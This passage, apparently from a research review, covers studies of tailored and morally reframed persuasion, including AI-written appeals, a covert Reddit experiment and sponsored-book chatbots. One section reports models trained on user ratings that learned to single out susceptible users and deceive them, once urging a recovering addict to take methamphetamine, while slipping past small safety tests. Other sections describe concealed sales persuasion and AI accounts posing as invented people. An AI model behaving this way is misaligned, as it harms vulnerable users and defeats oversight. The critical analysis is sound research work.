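Feinberg and Willer tested arguments reframed to fit the reader's moral values on four issues. For example, some conservatives read that same-sex couples are proud and patriotic Americans, and others read that all citizens deserve equal treatment. Some liberals read that the military helps disadvantaged people overcome poverty, and others read that it unites the nation and makes it great. Among people who were clearly liberal or conservative, the reframed arguments mostly raised support by 0.4 to 0.6 points on a five-point scale.

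Two of the four experiments compared reframed arguments only with arguments based on the wrong values, which can make matching look more effective than it is. The same-sex marriage experiment also had a neutral group, who read about the history of skiing. Conservatives who read the patriotic argument supported same-sex marriage about half a point more than that group did, while the equality argument made no detectable difference. Here, at least, the reframed argument seems to have changed minds and not just avoided annoying people.

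Experiments about candidates have found larger effects. Voelkel and Feinberg (2017), in *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*, showed people messages attacking Donald Trump ten weeks before the 2016 election. Conservatives who read that he had been disloyal to his country rated their likelihood of voting for him at 56 out of 100, compared with 75 among those who read that he treated Muslims unfairly. But only 85 conservatives took part, the confidence interval for the 19-point difference was 6 to 32, and there was no neutral comparison group.

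Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer ran two experiments with a total of 4,138 participants, and one experiment used a nationally representative sample. A fictional Democrat presented the same progressive economic policies either in terms of patriotism, family and tradition or in terms of equality and social justice. The patriotic version raised support among conservatives by 13 points on a 100-point scale in the first experiment and 10 in the second, without significantly reducing support among liberals.

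There is less evidence that these appeals have lasting effects or change behavior. In *Moral reframing of messages about mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Kaplan, Vaccaro and colleagues (2023) showed short videos to 597 American conservatives. Appeals to protecting the community and the country weakened anti-mask beliefs more than scientific information did, and the change lasted at least a week. In *Moral Foundational Framing and Its Impact on Attitudes and Behaviours*, appeals to care and fairness made people more willing to vote for a candidate who supported refugees, but didn't change their views on refugee policy or their behavior toward refugees.

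The evidence that appealing to people's moral values changes their minds about climate change has weakened. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026), in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, repeated research from *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, a 2016 paper by Wolsko and colleagues on moral appeals for conservation. Appeals to conservative values did not narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives in either of the two new studies.

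### An argument that works on both sides

Jansson and Strimling's experiment raises a different problem for reframing. In 2018, they asked 375 Americans about nine positions, including universal healthcare and a ban on pornography, and asked again about a week later. Before answering the second time, some participants read a short binding argument for each position, others read an individualizing argument, and the rest read no argument. The table shows the average change in agreement on a scale from −100 to 100.

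| | No argument | Binding argument | Individualizing argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | −3.5 | +4.5 | +5.7 |
| Liberals | −3.3 | −5.5 | +5.6 |

Compared with reading nothing, individualizing arguments moved both liberals and conservatives by about 9 points (4.5 on a 0 to 100 scale). Binding arguments moved conservatives by 8 points and had no significant effect on liberals. A campaign with these two sets of arguments would therefore do best to send everyone the individualizing ones. Tailoring by ideology would gain nothing, even though the two groups respond very differently to binding arguments.

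Feinberg and Willer found that fairness arguments didn't move conservatives on same-sex marriage. Jansson and Strimling's results may differ partly because they averaged over nine issues, which they did because results for any single issue are noisy. Their arguments were also much shorter than Feinberg and Willer's.

Their results are more favorable to tailoring messages to people's measured values. Among participants who read binding arguments, each extra point on the binding foundations was associated with about 7 points more movement toward the position, even after adjusting for ideology. Many reframing studies don't use people's measured values. Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) distinguish between tailoring to the value a person ranks highest and presuming that value from their politics, which would give the wrong message to a conservative who cares most about fairness.

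### When a model writes the appeal

*The Moral Debater* (2022) describes an early attempt to generate moral arguments by computer. People ranked three arguments on each topic: a binding one, an individualizing one and one with no particular moral focus. Conservatives ranked one of the two moral arguments first 75% of the time, and liberals 63%. Random ranking would give 67%, so neither figure shows a strong preference for moral arguments. But liberals liked the binding arguments least, ranking them first 23% of the time.

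Matz and colleagues tested ChatGPT's moral appeals alongside its personality-matched advertisements. For each of the five moral foundations, they asked it to write a short political ad in favor of climate action, tailored to people who score high on that foundation. Then 192 people imagined five politicians giving these ads as speeches and divided 100 points among the speeches according to how persuasive they were. Because the total was fixed, general enthusiasm for climate action couldn't affect the result.

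People who scored higher on fairness gave more points to the fairness speech (coefficient 0.25, on the same scale as the personality results). The same was true of authority (0.22) and loyalty (0.17), but the coefficients for care and purity were close to zero. More liberal participants gave more points to the care and fairness speeches combined (0.22).

In a follow-up, 196 people read the speeches one at a time and said how much they would donate to each politician's campaign, up to $100. For each standard deviation more liberal people were, the gap between what they would give for the liberal and conservative speeches shifted by about $2 toward the liberal ones. Another 320 people each read only the fairness or the loyalty speech, and they still rated it as more effective when it matched their politics. But matching had no clear effect on donations (0.08, interval −0.14 to 0.30). Nobody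 in these studies reported their views on climate policy both before and after reading.

The speeches also suggest that ChatGPT represented the values rather shallowly. The loyalty speech uses "loyalty" or "loyal" four times, and its fourth paragraph is almost the same as the fairness speech's, with one value swapped for the other. Matz and colleagues checked beforehand that the speeches suited the intended foundations, but a reader can recognize an appeal to loyalty without thinking it sounds like someone who holds that value.

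Newer models can at least identify the foundations. GPT-4 correctly labeled all 18 of Jansson and Strimling's arguments as binding or individualizing. This result doesn't show whether it could write an argument that a conservative would consider a fair account of their views.

### Why did the moral prompt do worse?

In the large conversation study by Hackenburg and colleagues, models told to use moral reframing were significantly less persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. However, no participant filled in a moral values questionnaire, so the models had to guess which values mattered to someone from the conversation or, if they had a profile of the person, from clues such as the person's stated reasons. The researchers decided at random, separately from the instruction, whether to supply a profile.

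The two results are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Matz and colleagues compared moral appeals with other moral appeals, and found that people tend to prefer the ones that fit their values. Hackenburg and colleagues compared moral appeals with whatever else the model would have said. A persuader making a moral argument might do best to match it to the listener's values, but a different kind of argument might work better still.

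Moral appeals may have done badly because they left less room for facts, which worked best in that study. Telling the model to draw out and listen to the person's views before arguing, a technique called deep canvassing, also worked less well than the basic instruction. A model that knew someone's measured values might still be more persuasive if it used them, especially if it could supply just as many facts.

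### Translation or pandering?

Supporters of moral reframing see it as a respectful way to argue. Willer told Stanford News that morality can divide people but "can also be a bridge". People who disagree about what matters most still have to make laws together, so they need to offer reasons the other side can accept. A speaker doesn't have to hold a value to point out truthfully that a policy serves it. An atheist can remind a church that its teachings favor helping refugees. The usual alternative, arguing from one's own values, can also be disrespectful. Many of the liberals in Feinberg and Willer's experiment dismissed the values of the people they were trying to convince.

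One objection to appealing to a listener's own moral values is that the speaker gives reasons they don't hold themselves and may spread ideas they reject. Feinberg and Willer's purity argument for universal healthcare was that having uninsured people means having more unclean, infected and diseased Americans. Many supporters of universal healthcare would find that degrading. Moral appeals may also make disagreements harder to settle, because people compromise less once they see an issue as a matter of right and wrong, as Kaplan and colleagues note.

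Whether reframing is manipulative depends partly on what the listener comes to believe. In the military spending experiment, liberals who read the fairness argument became more likely to think that the military reduces inequality, and this statistically accounted for their greater support. That belief is about the policy and is true or false no matter who argues for it. In the experiments with the fictional Democrat, the factor that statistically accounted for conservatives' greater support was how far they thought the candidate shared their values. If a real candidate didn't share those values, these voters would have been misled, much like the religious voters in Gorin's example. Both analyses rest on correlations, so they don't prove that these beliefs caused the change.

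Language models make this kind of deception easier. Everyone can hear the arguments a candidate makes in public, but a model can send a loyalty argument to one voter and a fairness argument to their neighbor. The voters may not notice anything insincere. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) compared untailored political messages by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with messages by ordinary people. Text-analysis software gave the models' language an average authenticity score of 7, compared with 30 for the human messages. But readers rated the human and AI authors as about equally authentic, and 94% of those asked about a model's message thought a human had written it.

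## Can a model work out the attributes itself and use them?

In most experiments so far, people filled in a questionnaire and the researchers gave the answers to the model. Outside an experiment, a persuader often has no questionnaire and must infer what someone is like from what they write or do. Models can carry out every step of this, but there is little evidence that it makes them more persuasive. Only two of the main studies below tested whether a model with inferred information changed real people's opinions, and neither shows that accurate inferences made the model more persuasive.

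### From text to argument and back

The model estimates a person's attributes from their text or another signal and chooses an argument to suit those attributes. It can then use the person's reply to revise its estimate and choose again.

In one example from *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for persuasive conversation, a simulated user mentioned being a "lab tech". The persuading model inferred that the user had a rigorous, scientific outlook. It then argued by separating metaphor from reality, and the user came to agree. Another simulated user complained that protests block traffic and bother people's friends. The model inferred that this user cared about practical effects, so it stopped arguing from abstract principles and described what protests achieve.

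Some systems revise their estimates with a formula. Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT*, built an insurance sales agent that keeps running scores for each customer's trust and price sensitivity, and updates them during the conversation:

new score = γ × old score + (1 − γ) × latest signal

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the score changes. Suppose γ is 0.8, a customer's trust score is 0.5, and their latest message suggests complete trust, which counts as 1. The new score is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, so the message raises the score by only 0.1.

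This process can fail at any step. A model may misjudge the person, judge them correctly but pick a poor argument, or mistake a polite reply for agreement. Experiments that skip a step can't show how well the whole process works. For example, Simchon and colleagues warned of an automated "manipulation machine" that would infer people's personalities and write political ads to match, but they measured their participants' openness with a questionnaire.

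### How often must the profile be right?

In the earlier example with two equal groups, sending everyone message A gained 6 points on average, and perfect tailoring gained 7. If the profiles are wrong and each group gets the other's message, group 1 gains 5 points from message B and group 2 gains 4 from message A, for an average of 4.5.

Let p be the share of people in each group whose profile is right. Tailoring does exactly as well as the generic message when

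7p + 4.5(1 − p) = 6

which gives p = 0.6. Tailoring therefore beats the generic message only when the profile is right more than 60% of the time. Guessing at random would gain 5.75 points, which is worse than not tailoring at all. A profile that is right 70% of the time would gain 6.25, only a quarter of the benefit of a perfect one.

The profile has to be more accurate when the generic message is better. Message C added 7 points in both groups, and the best tailoring gave A to group 1 and C to group 2, for an average of 7.5. Swapping those two messages lowers the average to 5.5, so tailoring beats sending everyone C only if the profile is right more than 75% of the time.

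A persuader can reduce the damage by tailoring only when it is confident. Suppose a model is right about 90% of the people in one half of each group and only guesses about the rest, making it right 70% of the time overall. With only A and B to choose from, tailoring for everyone gains 6.25 points, while tailoring for the first half and sending A to the rest gains about 6.4.

In this example, being "right" means knowing which message works best on someone. A model can guess a person's age and gender correctly and still not know that. In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, even messages tailored to correct attributes did worse on average than generic ones, so guessing the attributes perfectly would not have given tailored messages an advantage.

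### The covert test on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tried this on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. They used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Posters can award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view.

The researchers described their method and results in an unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions:

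- **Tailored:** One language model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and estimated their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Other models used these attributes to write a reply.
- **Generic:** The models saw only the post.
- **Community-styled:** A version of GPT-4o wrote the reply after fine-tuning on past comments that had earned deltas.

In every condition, the system drafted 16 replies and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. An account that appeared to belong to a person then posted the winner, usually after about 15 minutes. The table shows how often these comments earned a delta, along with the rate for ordinary comments by the forum's users.

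| Type of comment | Earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-styled | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

Tailored comments earned deltas 1.2 percentage points more often than generic ones. If the 478 posts were split about equally among the three conditions, each had roughly 160 comments, and the difference comes to about two deltas. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −7 to +10 points. Tailoring raised the odds of a delta by about 9%. The corresponding figure in the original debates was 49%, but the Reddit experiment was too small to rule out an effect of either size.

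The comparison with humans looks much more impressive, but the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human commenters, who chose which ones to answer. Those commenters may also have spent only a minute on a comment, while the system chose the best of 16 drafts. The researchers did report that their results held up after adjusting for how quickly each comment appeared.

### Consent and the response

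The posters had not agreed to take part and didn't know that a model had profiled them or that they were arguing with one. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The accounts also invented life histories. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* reports that one account posed as a male survivor of sexual assault and another as a Black man who disagreed with the Black Lives Matter movement. According to the draft, a member of the team had reviewed every comment to keep out harmful or unethical content.

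The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after they had collected the data. They apologized for breaking the rules but argued that the topic was important enough to justify it. The moderators made the experiment public on April 26. They objected to the profiling as invasive and argued that the team had switched to personalization without another ethics review, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users scrapped study after backlash*. In a formal complaint to the university, they asked for a public apology and asked that the study not be published.

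Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level." Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but indicated that the lead researcher had received a warning. The researchers then abandoned the study.

### Why the draft is weak evidence

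The team wrote the draft while the experiment was still running, and it never became a full paper. It covers 1,061 posts, but the researchers dropped more than half because they were later deleted. If one kind of reply made people more likely to delete their posts, the remaining posts would no longer be comparable across groups.

A delta is also a rough measure of persuasion. Posters award it in public, sometimes after conceding only a small point, and nobody measured their opinions before and after the exchange. Forum members pointed out that the researchers couldn't be sure every poster was human.

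The draft doesn't report how accurate the inferred attributes were, and the experiment had no false targeting condition. So if tailoring really added little, the inferences may have been wrong, or tailoring to correct ones may not have made the model more persuasive.

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released, and found that 43% claimed an identity or personal experience for the supposed author. They argue that personalization can affect who appears to be speaking as well as what each person reads. A model that infers that someone is a veteran could pretend to be one too. But the released comments aren't labeled by condition, so other researchers can't check whether tailored comments invented identities more often, or repeat the comparison between conditions.

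### Heart rate and pupil size

A model can also adapt to signals that people don't know they are giving. For *Sensed but Not Told*, researchers at Adelaide University had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset that recorded their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two conversations, the model received figures showing how much both measures had varied during the person's latest turn, along with the person's resting levels. Until after the second conversation, participants didn't know that the model could use these signals.

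Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the model's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Once they knew, the gap shrank to 0.33 points, although fatigue or practice may partly explain this, because those conversations always came last.

Across all four conversations, participants' opinions also moved 0.57 points further toward the model's position on a seven-point scale when the model had the signals (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). That is about 9.5 points on a 0 to 100 scale, while the entire effect of talking to a model without a profile was 8.5 points in the large conversation study by Hackenburg and colleagues. It seems unlikely that heart rate and pupil size could add more than that, so the true effect is probably a lot smaller.

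The model also received instructions with the signals, telling it to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt. In a preliminary test, judges noticed emotional adaptation in almost all replies written with both the signals and an instruction to use them. They noticed it in 15% of their judgments when the model had only the instruction, and in 3% when it had only the signals. The main experiment had no condition with false targeting, such as giving the model someone else's heart rate.

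The model also asked fewer questions when it had the signals. On average, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% when it didn't have them. Making more statements instead might have seemed more persuasive regardless of how the listener felt.

### Replies that draw on past posts

Posting history can also help a model write counterspeech, replies that challenge abusive messages or try to calm the people who post them. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) had Llama 2 13B, a fairly small and old model from Meta, answer 128 abusive comments from political forums on Reddit. They gave some versions earlier messages in the thread, ten of the commenter's past posts, or both. They also fine-tuned some versions on counterspeech or ordinary Reddit conversations.

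They then asked 4,797 crowdworkers how likely the replies were to bring the commenter back to a civil discussion. Half saw only the abusive comment and the reply, and rated the version that used both the thread and the past posts as more persuasive than the generic one. The other half also saw information about the conversation and the commenter, and in that group only the version that used the thread alone was significantly better on this question.

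The experiment therefore doesn't show that someone's past posts add anything useful to the current conversation. Replies that used both were also about a third longer than generic ones, which may have made them seem more convincing.

Four fine-tuned versions did worse than the generic one. One of these had the same thread and past posts as the successful version, but 91% of its replies made no recognizable attempt to moderate the commenter's behavior, so the information about the commenter was of little use.

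The people who wrote the abusive comments never saw these replies, so the ratings are only onlookers' guesses. Cima and colleagues cite a field experiment in which Bär and colleagues found that replies tailored to each hateful post could make people more abusive, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posts. Those replies were tailored to the post and not to the person's history, but the result is a good reason to doubt the onlookers' ratings.

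### Predicting which argument will work

A model can use someone's history to predict which existing argument will persuade them, instead of writing a tailored message. In *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this without sending anyone new messages, using old r/changemyview discussions in which deltas mark the comments that changed someone's view.

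The first model in their system writes a question about the poster that might matter for the topic, such as whether they put individual autonomy before collective benefit in health care. The system then searches the poster's earlier posts and comments for relevant ones, and a second model summarizes them in a profile. A third model uses the profile to predict whether a comment will earn a delta. The researchers trained the first two models by rewarding questions and profiles that led to better predictions.

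With Llama 3.3 70B making the predictions, the profiles raised the F1 score from 33% to 47%. This score combines the share of predicted deltas that were real with the share of real deltas that the model identified. Given one comment that had earned a delta and one that hadn't, the model ranked the successful one higher only slightly more often with a profile (68% of the time) than without (65%). With GPT-4o mini, the F1 score rose only from 25% to 28%, and ranking accuracy fell slightly. Some of the gain in F1 may therefore come from a better cutoff for predicting a delta, rather than from more information about the person.

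The trained profiles did better than purely demographic ones with all three models that made predictions. This fits Teeny and Matz's view that demographics are a poor basis for tailoring. However, the three models disagreed almost completely about which of a person's past posts were most useful. If the posts revealed what persuades someone, the models should have agreed more often.

### Simulated users and agents with memory

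Han and colleagues tested the whole process, but mostly on simulated users. DeepSeek-V3.2 played nearly 700 people in debates, counseling sessions and everyday situations, such as someone asking for a lift to the airport. Each simulated person had a written profile that the persuading model wasn't normally given. DeepSeek-V3.2 also used a nine-point scale to judge how far the persuader had influenced each person.

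In debates, giving ten persuaders the true profile and telling them to plan around it raised their scores by 18% on average. Han and colleagues then trained a small model to infer the profile from the conversation, and gave its guesses to two of the persuaders. They also gave these two a wrong profile, the least similar one in their database. The table shows the average scores across all three settings.

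| Persuader | No profile | Wrong profile | Inferred profile | True profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.05 | 3.74 | 4.26 | 4.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.47 | 4.56 | 5.05 | 5.30 |

The inferred profiles captured 28% of the benefit of a true profile for Qwen3-8B and 70% for DeepSeek-V3.2, although they were not very accurate. Their similarity to the true profile was 50 to 53 on a scale where a perfect match scores 100, compared with 43 to 48 for the wrong profiles. Han and colleagues conclude that a persuader needs the details that matter for the conversation more than a complete description of the person.

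In debates, even a wrong profile raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 4.81 to 5.17, about a third of the gain from the true profile. Planning around any profile may have helped it argue. But with everyday requests, wrong profiles made both persuaders less effective.

In longer debates of six turns, personalization scores leveled off earlier than persuasion scores. This suggests that the models formed a picture of the user early and didn't improve it much afterward.

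The benefits are probably smaller with real people. The true profile contains the same description that tells DeepSeek-V3.2 how to play the user, and no profile could describe a real person so completely. The researchers compared five people with simulated versions of them over 50 conversations. The persuasion scores correlated at 0.45, so the simulations were only a rough guide to how the people responded.

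Kirti and colleagues studied an agent that keeps information about its customers from year to year. They created 60 simulated people who renewed their car insurance annually from 2015 to 2025 and sometimes had an accident, got married or lost a job between renewals. The agent stores past conversations, the customer's estimated current attitudes, which persuasive strategies worked, and how earlier price negotiations went. It also stores explanations of why particular replies seemed persuasive.

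Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the persuasive appeal of the agent's replies from 1 to 5. When the agent ran on a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, it scored 4.10, against 3.79 for the best simpler alternative and 3.25 for the same model without the added memory. With a stronger model, GLM-5.1, it scored 4.74, only 0.06 more than a system that just kept a running summary of past conversations.

Removing any single part of the memory lowered the small model's score to less than 2.6, well below its score with no added memory. This is hard to explain if each part simply supplied useful information, because losing one should then have removed only some of the benefit. Either the system is very fragile or the ratings are unreliable. Gemini, the judge, had also written the customers' replies when the researchers created the conversations, so the test wasn't independent of the judge.

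Three human annotators also preferred the agent to another memory system. In 75 comparisons, they judged it better at moving toward a sale 44 times and worse 20 times. But they were judging transcripts, and no real customers were deciding whether to buy insurance.

### Learning whom to manipulate

In all of these systems, someone designed the model to infer attributes or adapt to them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that a model can learn to do this without being told to. The researchers trained models to get good ratings from simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversations and requests for advice. The models learned to manipulate and deceive the users who rewarded such behavior. In one conversation, a model encouraged a recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the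 week.

Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A simple calculation shows why training can lead to this. Suppose an honest reply always earns a rating of 0.5, while a manipulative one earns 1 from susceptible users and 0 from everyone else. The average ratings are then:

- **Always honest:** 0.5
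- **Always manipulative:** 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02
- **Manipulative only with susceptible users:** 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51

The third strategy gets the highest ratings, so training for high ratings rewards a model for working out who is susceptible, even if nobody gives it a profile or tells it which attributes matter. The behavior is also easy to miss, because a safety test on 100 randomly chosen users would include no susceptible ones about 13% of the time.

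Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. These measures helped in some settings, but in others the models learned subtler forms of manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the experiments show that this kind of training can produce such behavior but don't measure how often it does with real people. A model can learn to target susceptible users only if something in their messages reveals that they are susceptible.

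Later work makes parts of this more plausible. Han and colleagues trained their small profile-inferring model only on debates, but its guesses also raised average persuasion scores in counseling and everyday requests, so the ability to infer profiles can carry over to situations outside a model's training. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively flattering, and said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed. The updated model flattered users in general, so this isn't evidence that it had learned to pick out susceptible people.

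## Does tailoring make everyday assistants and shopping chatbots more influential?

Most people who open a chatbot want help with a decision, not a debate. They often know little about the subject and may have no opinion for the chatbot to overcome. Many assistants now tailor their help using what they remember about a person's job, hobbies and earlier chats. Experiments suggest that assistants can have a lot of influence on people who are seeking advice or shopping, but researchers have traced little of that influence to tailoring.

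### Advice against the experts

In the flood-defense experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 407 British participants read that experts wanted a fictional city to set aside money for the risks of a new flood barrier, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They then questioned a GPT-5.4 assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterwards they answered both questions again.

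The assistant used the same pre-written arguments with everyone, but for half of the participants it openly tied its explanations to their work, studies or hobbies, using analogies and familiar terms. The researchers also varied its tone. The warm version, unlike the neutral one, praised people's questions and used emojis.

| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Share of initial approvers who then rejected the budget |
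|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm, not tailored | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 56% |

After adjustment for participants' personality and experience with AI, tailoring made the neutral assistant 7.6 points less persuasive (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 14.2). It made the warm assistant 4.1 points more persuasive, but that difference was not significant. Averaged over both tones, tailoring lowered persuasion by 1.7 points (interval −6.4 to +2.9), so the experiment doesn't show that this kind of tailoring helps or hurts in general. The 7.6-point estimate may also be too high, because the study could reliably detect only effects of about 9.5 points or more.

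Tailored answers contained about 21 extra words that had nothing to do with the budget, which fits the idea that personal references distracted people from the arguments. Length alone can't explain the loss of persuasiveness, though, because tailoring added just as many words to the warm assistant's answers without making them less persuasive. Personal references may have suited a friendly assistant better than a neutral one.

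The effect on decisions was much larger than the effect on confidence. Before the chat, 71% of participants approved the budget, and afterwards 33% did. Of those who initially approved it, 57% changed their minds, compared with 9.5% of those who initially rejected it. The share of initial approvers who changed their minds didn't differ detectably between the four versions of the assistant, but each version had only about 70 initial approvers, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten points.

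The study had no comparison group that reconsidered the budget without talking to an assistant, so it can't show exactly how many of these changes the assistant caused. Many more people moved toward the assistant's position than away from it, which suggests that it caused most of the changes. The participants had nothing at stake and the scenario had no correct answer, so the results don't show that the assistant made people's decisions worse.

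This was also a narrow test of tailoring. The researchers told participants in the tailored conditions that the assistant would use their background, and the assistant kept reminding them of this in its answers. The profile changed the examples but never the arguments. An assistant that picked the arguments most relevant to each person without saying so might be more influential.

### Five days of relationship advice

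A single chat can't show what happens as an assistant gathers more information about someone. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people talked with a language model about their relationships, including how to set boundaries and repair strained relationships, for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the model. The first kept no information from day to day. The second received a summary of the person's earlier conversations, much as a commercial assistant with memory might. The third received a profile that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from a long questionnaire about the person's demographics, psychology, life events and hobbies. For example, a high score for enjoying difficult thinking became "likes mental challenges".

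Most of the changes over the five days happened with or without tailoring. People rated their closeness to the model at about 4.2 on average, and this rose by 0.15 points per session. They also came to find the model more competent and useful, became more willing to follow its advice, and described their conversations as deeper and more intimate. By the end, they were more likely to think it acceptable to share intimate information with a chatbot. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, some of these changes may have come from taking part in a five-day study about relationships.

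People noticed the tailoring, but it didn't make them feel closer to the model, more regretful about sharing information, or more comfortable asking chatbots for advice.

To measure overreliance, the researchers asked participants to think of unusual uses for a household object, with suggestions from the AI. They led participants to believe that their bonus depended partly on giving plausible answers. Neither kind of tailoring made people accept significantly more of the AI's impossible suggestions. People whose model had memory accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions than people with the untailored model (P = 0.027), but this was one of many exploratory comparisons that the researchers did not correct for, so the difference may be due to chance.

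After the first session, people in both tailored groups were less willing to follow the model's advice than the untailored group, by 0.34 points with memory and 0.39 with the survey profile. The gap narrowed over the following days, especially in the survey group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find a model intrusive if it seems to know them too soon. But in the first session, the model with memory had no stored information about the person and differed from the untailored model only in its instructions for using personal information. Those instructions may themselves have made its advice less appealing.

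People in all three groups reported revealing similar amounts about themselves, but when the researchers counted the pieces of personal information in their messages, the number rose faster with memory than without tailoring. The average count was 3.3 with memory and 3.0 without tailoring, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. If the effect is real, people could tell a model more because it remembers what they said before, which would then give it more to remember.

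The survey profile had one significant effect among the comparisons planned in advance. After the trial, people in the survey-profile group were more comfortable asking human experts for advice than people who had used the untailored model. This is the opposite of what one would expect if tailoring made people dependent on the assistant.

The researchers designed the trial to detect effects of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones. They also told the models not to guess at attributes people hadn't stated. Most importantly, the models weren't set up to steer anyone toward a particular decision, so the trial is evidence about how tailoring affects trust and openness, and only indirect evidence about persuasion.

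### A chatbot that sells books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had models promote sponsored books. In two experiments, 2,012 American e-book readers each chose one book from a catalog of 5,495, expecting to receive it. The software randomly picked a fifth of the books they saw to be sponsored, so people who ignored any promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

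Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. Others talked to a chatbot running one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one of the four chatbot groups, the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. In the other three, the researchers instructed it to persuade people to choose the sponsored books.

Afterwards, the researchers asked people whether they had noticed any promotion and, if so, which books they thought the system had favored. A person's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no promotion.

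| Shopping condition | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no significant difference by itself. Telling the chatbot to persuade raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points, and the five models didn't differ significantly. That increase is about four times the effect of political conversations on opinions in the large study by Hackenburg and colleagues, although the two outcomes are not directly comparable. A choice among unfamiliar novels is much easier to influence than a political opinion, because a reader may like several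 of the options about equally and the chatbot controls which books appear and how they are described.

Adding a warning and labels lowered the rate by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The interval runs from a drop of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so the labels may have had a moderate effect that the study couldn't confirm. The comparison is also less reliable than one within a single experiment, because the researchers tested the labels about two weeks after the experiment on unlabeled persuasion had ended, with people who took part at that later time.

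When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, 40.7% of people chose a sponsored book, which was 20.5 points lower than with open persuasion but still well above the rates for placement alone. Only 14.6% of people in this group reported noticing any bias. A company that wanted to avoid detection would therefore persuade fewer people, at least with these models and instructions.

The researchers also offered everyone a dollar in place of their book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the conditions. After people learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion group. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had created genuine conviction. The result suggests that people valued the promoted books about as much as people in the other groups valued their own choices. But most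 participants in every group preferred a dollar to a book that cost at least $2.99, so persuading them to spend their own money could be a lot harder.

### Did the shopping chatbots use a profile?

The researchers do not report giving the models a profile of each shopper, but the chatbots often tailored their descriptions to tastes that people mentioned while shopping. When told to persuade, they linked sponsored books to those tastes 65 percentage points more often than other books. The gap was 33 points in the concealed version.

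Conversations with a larger gap of this kind were more likely to end with the user choosing a sponsored book. But the strongest predictors of that choice were warnings and caveats about the other books, and flat, minimal descriptions of them. Suppose someone asks for a slow, atmospheric mystery. The chatbot might explain at length why the sponsored book is perfect for them, then call a better match "a solid thriller" that some readers may find slow. Playing down the better match this way works on almost anyone and requires no knowledge of the person.

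These are only correlations, because the models chose their own techniques in response to each customer. Someone who described their tastes in detail might have been easier to tailor to and also easier to persuade. To isolate the effect of tailoring, the researchers would have needed another group in which the chatbot promoted sponsored books without referring to the person's preferences. The 34.4 points are the effect of giving a chatbot a sales goal, and it is unknown how much of that effect came from tailoring.

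The experiment may also understate what a well-informed seller could do. Its sponsored books were chosen at random from the search results, whereas a real advertiser could promote the products that best suit each customer. That would make the sale easier, but it would also make the recommendation more useful to the customer.

### How OpenAI uses chats to choose ads

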